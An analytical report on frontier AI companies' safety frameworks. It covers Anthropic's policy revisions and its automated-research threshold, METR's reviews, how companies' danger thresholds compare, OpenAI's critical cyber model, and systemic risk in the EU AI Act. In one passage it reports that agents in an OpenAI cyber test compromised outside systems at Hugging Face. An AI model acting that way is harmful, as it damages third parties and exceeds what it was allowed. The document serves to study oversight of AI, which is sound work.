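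On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have access to the systems that process a model's weights or can request it. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so in April a reader could have taken ASL-3 to include protection against a determined engineer. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic had to meet the standard for the first time later that month.

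Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company could no longer rule out that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but had not established that it did. The label therefore meant that the company was unsure, but readers who remembered the 2023 scale could easily have thought it meant the model was dangerous.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic reports that the policy made its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, as the company had hoped. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It found that it could implement the whole standard at reasonable cost.

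Anthropic had also hoped that competitors would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic can't take credit for all of them, since 16 companies had promised governments in 2024 to define thresholds for severe risk, but its example clearly helped spread the format. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish such frameworks.

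The thresholds were much less useful for persuading others that a risk had arrived. Anthropic had expected that when a model reached an important threshold, it could show the evidence to governments and competitors and ask them to act too. But when models approached thresholds, the company couldn't tell whether they had passed them, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

Biology is its main example. Claude models came to pass most of the quick, easy tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, because a model that answers questions correctly may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

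The same difficulty has arisen with manipulation. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic tested how well a version without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign. That version scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy to distinguish among strong models, and because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

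Anthropic had expected that everyone would recognise when a model crossed one of its thresholds, but even its own specialists, with full access to the models, often couldn't tell. Such doubt is a good reason for a company to strengthen its own safeguards but, as Anthropic acknowledges, a much weaker reason for a competitor or a government to accept burdens.

Anthropic also blames both a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher levels. RAND, a research organisation, says a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible", and expects companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

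### Arguments in place of levels

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, has no levels for future models, because Anthropic concluded that listing controls for models that don't exist yet was too rigid. Anthropic kept "ASL-3" as a name for the protections it already had. For each threshold, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue. For example, if a model can significantly help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, its developer should have a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

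This resembles the nuclear industry's safety cases, and it suits a technology whose best safeguards may change within a year. But inspectors can agree more easily on whether a listed safeguard is in place than on whether an argument is strong. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. No third party has authority over all the leading developers, so for now Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments.

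The policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to secure its models against theft by powerful states at the highest research threshold, but the new policy makes this a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

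### The pause commitment and its footnote

Until 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that language, and their first reaction was rather negative. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act, while a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect.

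But the old promise had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in 2024. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

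Williams and Freund report that many people nevertheless understood the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The commitment therefore resembled a counterfeit boundary object, except that only one side was mistaken about the other's reading, since Anthropic had written the footnote. Someone who joined the company because of the commitment, or cited it to argue that a stricter law was unnecessary, would have relied on a stronger promise than Anthropic had made.

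They came to view the new version more favourably as they studied it. They think that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind its competitors or used the exception, and using the exception would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They prefer a company that openly drops a promise to one that keeps it in writing without intending to follow it. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

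Williams and Freund see value in two new kinds of document. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its staff use, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. But the company sets those goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They acknowledge that their defence depends heavily on what Anthropic does next.

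### How to tell that AI research has sped up

One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI systems that do AI research. If such systems greatly accelerated progress, every other danger in the policy might arrive before anyone could prepare for it. Anthropic has found this threshold especially hard to define.

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |
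| March 2025 (2.1) | Two separate thresholds: AI R&D-4 for the junior researcher's work, AI R&D-5 for dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 (3.0) | One threshold: a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
| July 2026 (3.4) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

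The doubling test is easy to misread. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two ordinary years of progress in one year, and progress of this kind multiplies. In its example, developers in an ordinary year use 3 times as much computing power, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", as if someone had trained a model the old way with nine times the computing power. A second ordinary year multiplies the total by nine again:

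9 × 9 = 81

A doubled rate therefore means an 81-fold scaleup in one year (9 × 9). Doubling 9 to get 18 gives the wrong threshold, because an 18-fold scaleup in a year is only about 1.3 times the ordinary pace.

The 2025 version used the same method with larger numbers. Anthropic estimated that each year between 2018 and 2024, computing power grew 4.2-fold, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient and refinements after training added a factor of 3. The product is about 35, and 35 squared is 1,225, which the company rounded to 1,000. The third factor was an informal estimate, and the calculation squares any error in it. If the true factor was 2, the threshold would fall to roughly 550.

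In 2026 Anthropic also changed the baselines for measuring progress. It now uses the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If human researchers alone had raised the yearly scaleup from 35-fold to 50-fold, a doubling would still require a scaleup of about 1,225-fold under the old test, but 2,500-fold under the new one. The change makes sense if the aim is to detect automation, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

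AI must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic applied this condition in April 2026, according to *Overview*, an outside summary of the system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview. It measured an acceleration in progress of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on the start date it used. It attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers, and so judged that the threshold had not been crossed.

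In July the company added that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This could happen if other obstacles offset the help from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. A regulator worried about how much research people have already handed over to AI might want a threshold that is reached well before then.

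The amount of work researchers produce is a poor guide to how fast their research is advancing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Yet in August 2026 the company publicly estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. More code doesn't bring a proportional gain in capability if, for example, experiments still have to wait for computing power.

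### November 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had doubted Anthropic's reasoning about automated research for some time. In May it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

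The next dispute was over whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

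On 5 November METR published a broader study, with access to much more internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speedup. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). With that much uncertainty, nobody can reliably tell 1.97 from 2. The doubling test looks far more exact than the weapons threshold, but it is also ambiguous near the cutoff.

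Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it disclosed its view of the threshold in documents for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the changes from one filing to the next. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It added in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 2 November, that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

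Eight days later, Anthropic announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

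The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out. The system card covers one model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. The filing covers the pace of progress across models, and since the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling, a forecast is enough. This rule is sensible because test scores reflect how fast research was going months earlier, and a company that waited for them might act too late.

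One threshold now covers both a model's ability and a company's rate of progress, much as "ASL" once covered both models and safeguards. This is a problem because some of the policy's duties depend on which is meant. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, it isn't clear that this requirement applies. Another commitment applies if Anthropic has built or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

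Under the 2025 policy, an actual or projected doubling would have required at least ASL-4 security, a standard Anthropic never fully defined. The 2026 policy instead calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of critical AI development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow.

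The share sale also gave prospective investors a reason to read about the threshold. The company planned to sell about 800 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. A prospective shareholder may read the announcement as a sign of faster products or costly delays, while a safety researcher reads it as a warning about losing control of AI development. Both would want to know which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when, but Zinner found none of this in the filing.

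Outsiders can't work it out for themselves either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up, which is a serious concern if acceleration is the danger, but the people who would bear the consequences of a mistake have to take the forecast on trust.

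In December, discussion turned to a simpler shared measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published his company's record of pretraining loss. He proposed that each developer commit not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures and welcomed work on a common measure, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two companies could report the same loss for models with very different abilities.

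## Danger thresholds compared across AI companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the promise. The companies did not agree on where those thresholds lay or what they should measure. A threshold could refer to a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

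The text is more specific about procedure. Each company had to explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and take advice from its home government "as appropriate". If it couldn't keep a model's risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Sunstein described agreements in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The companies did nearly the reverse, sharing a reason, preventing severe harm, while each decided for itself what would trigger action.

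The UK government announced that 27 countries had also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds. In July 2026 the companies were still using their own.

### What twelve frameworks share

METR compared twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine contain capability thresholds. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model and some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and only eight for halting development.

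| Company | Capability thresholds | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Cohere | No | | Yes | | Child sexual exploitation, discrimination |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, misaligned models |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Models that copy and sustain themselves |
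| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other advanced autonomy |
| Naver | No | Yes | | | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Yes | | Manipulation, discrimination at scale |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Loss of control |

Biological weapons and cyberattacks each appear in eleven frameworks, and automated research appears in six. Only Cohere and NVIDIA include discrimination, so most of these companies use "safety" in the narrower sense of preventing catastrophes. Six of the original signatories are missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

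METR's tally records whether a framework contains an element, not how demanding that element is. For example, the table lists Anthropic as covering cyberattacks, but the version of Anthropic's framework that METR read had no cyber threshold. Anthropic had written that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present", and it dropped the category in February 2026.

### The same danger in three wordings

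In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of thresholds in three companies' safety frameworks. It used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025), version 3.2 of Anthropic's (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025). Anthropic has since revised its framework, while OpenAI was still applying version 2 in September 2026. The table gives each company's lowest threshold for the two most widely covered risks.

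| Risk and company | Kind of actor | Size of harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological: OpenAI, "High" | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | A known biological or chemical threat; OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Biological: Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | "Low to medium resourced" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
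| Biological: Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None in the threshold; the 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023 |
| Cyber: OpenAI, "High" | None named | Attacks on a larger scale, with the same definition of severe harm | None in the threshold |
| Cyber: Google DeepMind | None named | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
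| Cyber: Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Anterola and colleagues find the three biological thresholds fairly similar, because all of them concern people with limited expertise. But OpenAI and Anthropic describe these people's knowledge, while Google DeepMind describes their resources. A model that helped only very rich amateurs, or only unemployed microbiologists with few resources, could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's.

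The names of the levels are also misleading. Anthropic has given an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft gives education in the same subjects as an example of medium skill. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels", but Anterola and colleagues judge that its cyber threshold describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's "High" level. OpenAI's "Critical" level is far above that. If both companies announced that a model had reached a critical cyber level, a minister could easily think the announcements meant the same thing.

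### Why the baseline changes the answer

All three companies are interested in uplift, so each must decide what to compare its model with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a dangerous project. The chance is 4 in 1,000 with the models that rivals already sell and 5 in 1,000 with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as with the tools of 2021, but only 1.25 times as likely as with the rivals' models. A company that acts when a model doubles the chance would have to act under the first comparison but not the second.

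A baseline that includes the latest models can hide a large increase in danger. If each new model raises the chance of success by a quarter over the best one already on sale, no single release comes close to doubling it, but after eight releases the chance is about six times its starting level. Meta may have this problem, because it asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model would not meet that test if a competitor's model could do the same.

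OpenAI and Google DeepMind both leave earlier chatbots out of the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is a person limited to the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a person in today's world without generative AI, who could also use the research and better laboratory equipment that have appeared since 2021. OpenAI's comparison may therefore credit a model with help that came from those advances, which makes it the more cautious of the two. Anthropic's baseline is 2023, when people were already using ChatGPT, so a tester would have to decide whether ChatGPT counted as an online resource.

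OpenAI measures its threshold against a fixed baseline, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to relax its required safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protection. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

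Before relaxing its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not prevent it. If two companies had the same clause, each could relax its safeguards to just above those of the most careless developer.

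### Two sizes of severe harm at one company

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how its practices fit laws in California and the EU, and said the earlier one was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the earlier High and Critical thresholds almost word for word as its top two levels for cyber and biological risk, but it covers much smaller harms. It includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that come from state law. In the earlier framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

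The same description of a model's abilities is therefore used for two dangers that differ more than a hundredfold in financial damage. If those abilities are the right threshold for acting against the larger harm, they are probably not the right threshold for the smaller one. OpenAI says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a careful reader can allow for the difference, but someone who reads only one of them will not know about it.

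The list of risks also differs. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would handle the problem through usage rules and monitoring. The 2026 document includes "harmful manipulation" as a risk, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no graded levels for it.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI applied its highest cyber threshold for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On 3 September, it released the model broadly, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced cyber functions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

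The threshold led OpenAI to pause Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitor the model whenever it used tools, and delay parts of its development. Some of the delay was caused by a separate incident in which agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August some training of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would evolve.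 At the end of September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework for training safeguards was still in progress.

The framework supports two readings. One is that OpenAI met the condition by specifying the safeguards in its August and September announcements, and the other is that it wrote the standard while deciding whether the model met it. OpenAI's leadership has the final say, with oversight from a board committee, and people whose hospital or bank an attacker might target have no part in the decision.

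### Putting thresholds into one unit

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can compare and audit. They propose a common minimum, which any company could exceed, and a shared way to measure it. For cyber and biological risk, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each kind of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. The total is the extra harm that AI causes in an average year.

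The formula helps explain how OpenAI and Google DeepMind could disagree about one model. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what the model can do (a capability threshold), while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow (an outcome threshold). In the invented example below, a model crosses a capability threshold by carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended target in a test. The outcome threshold is $1 billion of extra harm a year.

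| Situation (all numbers invented) | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200 million | |
| Model is expensive to run | 1,100 | 12% | $2 million | $264 million | $64 million |
| Model is cheap to run | 6,000 | 12% | $2 million | $1,440 million | $1,240 million |

While the model is expensive, few criminals use it, and the extra harm stays well below the $1 billion outcome threshold. When the price falls, the harm exceeds that threshold even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. A capability threshold gives an earlier warning and is easier to test, but it can require costly safeguards for a model that would do little damage. An outcome threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but applying it requires predicting how criminals will behave.

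Anterola and colleagues then multiply the extra harm by a factor for how a company releases the model. Ordinary public access counts as 1. Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, count as 2, and access for vetted customers counts as a small fraction. The factor is useful for deciding on a release, but it makes the comparison less exact with Google DeepMind, which defines its levels by the danger a model would pose without safeguards. Vetting customers would reduce the calculated harm without moving the model below Google DeepMind's threshold.

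### A provisional floor for cyber risk

The proposed cyber floor is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model reaches the floor if it completes all the steps at least once within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

Both models came out in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards and restricted some access. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its policy did not require a particular response to its own model, the more capable of the two. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but it had made no prior commitment that outsiders could hold it to. Under the common floor, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

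Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't determine the result. This requirement makes no difference with the interval they chose, because a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Missing a real capability is the more serious problem. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and the company could then report that the model was below the floor. More attempts would reduce this error.

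The harm estimates are much weaker than the test. Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They say repeatedly that nearly everything else is their own judgement, including how they divide the damage among ten kinds of attack and how much each form of release reduces it. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, and access for vetted customers about $0.3 billion. They put one important probability of success at 60% based on the test, but get 8.4% when they multiply the probabilities for the separate stages of an attack.

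Their figures also show that the floor doesn't follow from the harm estimate. A model that never completed the test would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, roughly 50 times their $1 billion reference. Most of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, for which they assume that AI gives defenders no help. Anterola and colleagues accept that the floor needs a justification other than the dollar figures, and they base it on the change from models that always fail the test to models that sometimes pass.

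### Too little evidence for biology

Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor for biological weapons because sophisticated biological attacks are very rare. Experts can give opinions about hypothetical attackers, but there are almost no records of real attacks to check those opinions against. By contrast, criminals attack computers every day, so records of those attacks will eventually reveal a wrong estimate of cyber risk.

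Anthropic found that tests of written knowledge are a poor guide to how much practical help a model gives. Researchers have few accepted measures of that help. A person has to succeed at every stage of a task, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raises the chance at one stage from 80% to 100%, the overall chance rises by only a quarter, however well the model scores on a test of that stage.

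Trials of the whole process are more informative, but only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders can't repeat them. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic had set its warning level at 2. The later Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. These trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, and the apparent decline may not mean much either.

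Similar wording therefore hasn't given the companies a common threshold for biological risk. Anterola and colleagues describe what one would need, mainly expert estimates for the stages that now hold attackers back. They don't propose a number, but their description is more useful than a precise, unsupported minimum.

### A workable test for automated research

The third proposal concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". Google DeepMind's threshold is a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

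Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds require the same amount of extra progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three. Anthropic's threshold is a year at double the normal speed, which produces two years of progress, one more than normal. OpenAI's would be three months at five times the normal speed, which produces 15 months of progress, also a year more than normal. If OpenAI meant six months, its threshold would require twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

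The match also holds only at those exact speeds. A company that worked at four times the normal rate for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as either threshold implies, without ever crossing the common floor. METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic is a factor of about two, far below five.

The floor is at least easy to check using model release dates and scores on an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that combines results from many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier rate was 16.4, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, which is below the floor. This calculation doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration. It also leaves out the other version of OpenAI's threshold, a superhuman research agent, which could give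 a warning before the acceleration appeared in any scores.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, or say that the company "may consider" a pause. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues fear could let the whole industry lower its standards.

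Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made each commitment in writing, without assessing how good it was or whether the company kept it, so the percentages don't measure safety. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal by their own organisation, SaferAI, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently from how SaferAI recommends. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The comparison between companies is more informative than the totals. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

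### Would precise thresholds be better?

Anterola and colleagues argue that vague thresholds let a company release a model quickly, or with weak limits on access, while claiming to have made similar safety commitments to other companies. Customers and governments can't easily see the difference, so a company that sets a stricter threshold puts itself at a disadvantage and gets little credit. The companies know they depend on one another. Google DeepMind has written that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

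Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that methods for assessing these risks are still developing. Experience with the tests supports this. By 2026, models could solve about 93% of the tasks in one well-known hacking benchmark, so it could no longer be used to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. A company that had written a score on that benchmark into its policy would now have a precise but uninformative threshold.

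Anthropic has had a similar problem with wording. Its upper biological threshold covers models that "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In April 2026 the company wrote that, taken at face value, this description fitted "many models already". It considered that reading too literal, but said the wording didn't match the risks it was worried about and that it expected to revise it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a revision is an honest correction or just suits the company, which was also true of Anthropic's earlier change to its rule on models that copy themselves.

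The scores from Stelling and colleagues help to show how much of the companies' vagueness is avoidable. On risk analysis, the best practices of all twelve companies combined score only 39%, which suggests that nobody knows how to do it well. On governance, the combined best practices score 75%, but the median company scores 20%. Companies could name the person who can stop a release or bring in an internal auditor without any new science, yet the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero.

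Much of the vagueness in the three companies' thresholds is avoidable. Each company could state its baseline, say whether "novice" means someone with little knowledge or little money, and publish its reasons whenever it changes a definition. Each could also set the number of attempts and the computing budget before testing a model, and replace the test when it becomes too easy for models. Google DeepMind could say how many deaths or dollars it means by "severe scale" without waiting for a better biology test.

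## "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act and the International AI Safety Report

Companies that sell the most advanced AI models in the EU can no longer freely choose which dangers to assess, because the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risk", a term long used in banking. The International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments requested at the 2023 summit in Britain, uses the same term for one of its three risk categories, but that category contains almost nothing from the EU's main list of systemic risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and helped lead the drafting of the EU list.

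### From bank failures to AI models

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one institution will spread until the whole system stops working. A bank that fails can't repay the banks that lent to it, and some of them may then fail too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the idea from the bank runs of the 1930s to the crisis of 2008 and an EU regulation of 2010. Kaufman and Scott's influential definition contrasts "breakdowns in an entire system" with breakdowns in its individual parts. By that definition, a large loss confined to one bank is not a systemic breakdown.

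The AI Act keeps the idea that harm spreads, but limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other businesses' products. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products built on it.

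High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That many operations would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each did a million billion operations a second.

A developer whose model passes the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also amend the threshold when advances in technology make it out of date.

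A fixed computing threshold is a poor match for a definition that changes as the best models improve. As computing gets cheaper, more models that are far from the best pass the threshold. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Hacker and colleagues point out that the definition has the opposite problem. A model can lose its systemic risk in the legal sense because a rival releases a better one, even if the older model is as dangerous and as widely used as before.

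Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes another difference from finance. Financial systemic risk comes from connections inside the financial system, whereas many of the AI risks would come from a model's effects on society, such as damage to democratic institutions. Finance also has past banking crises that regulators can study in detail. Carey concludes that the Act uses "systemic risk" mostly as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do.

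### Weapons and jobs

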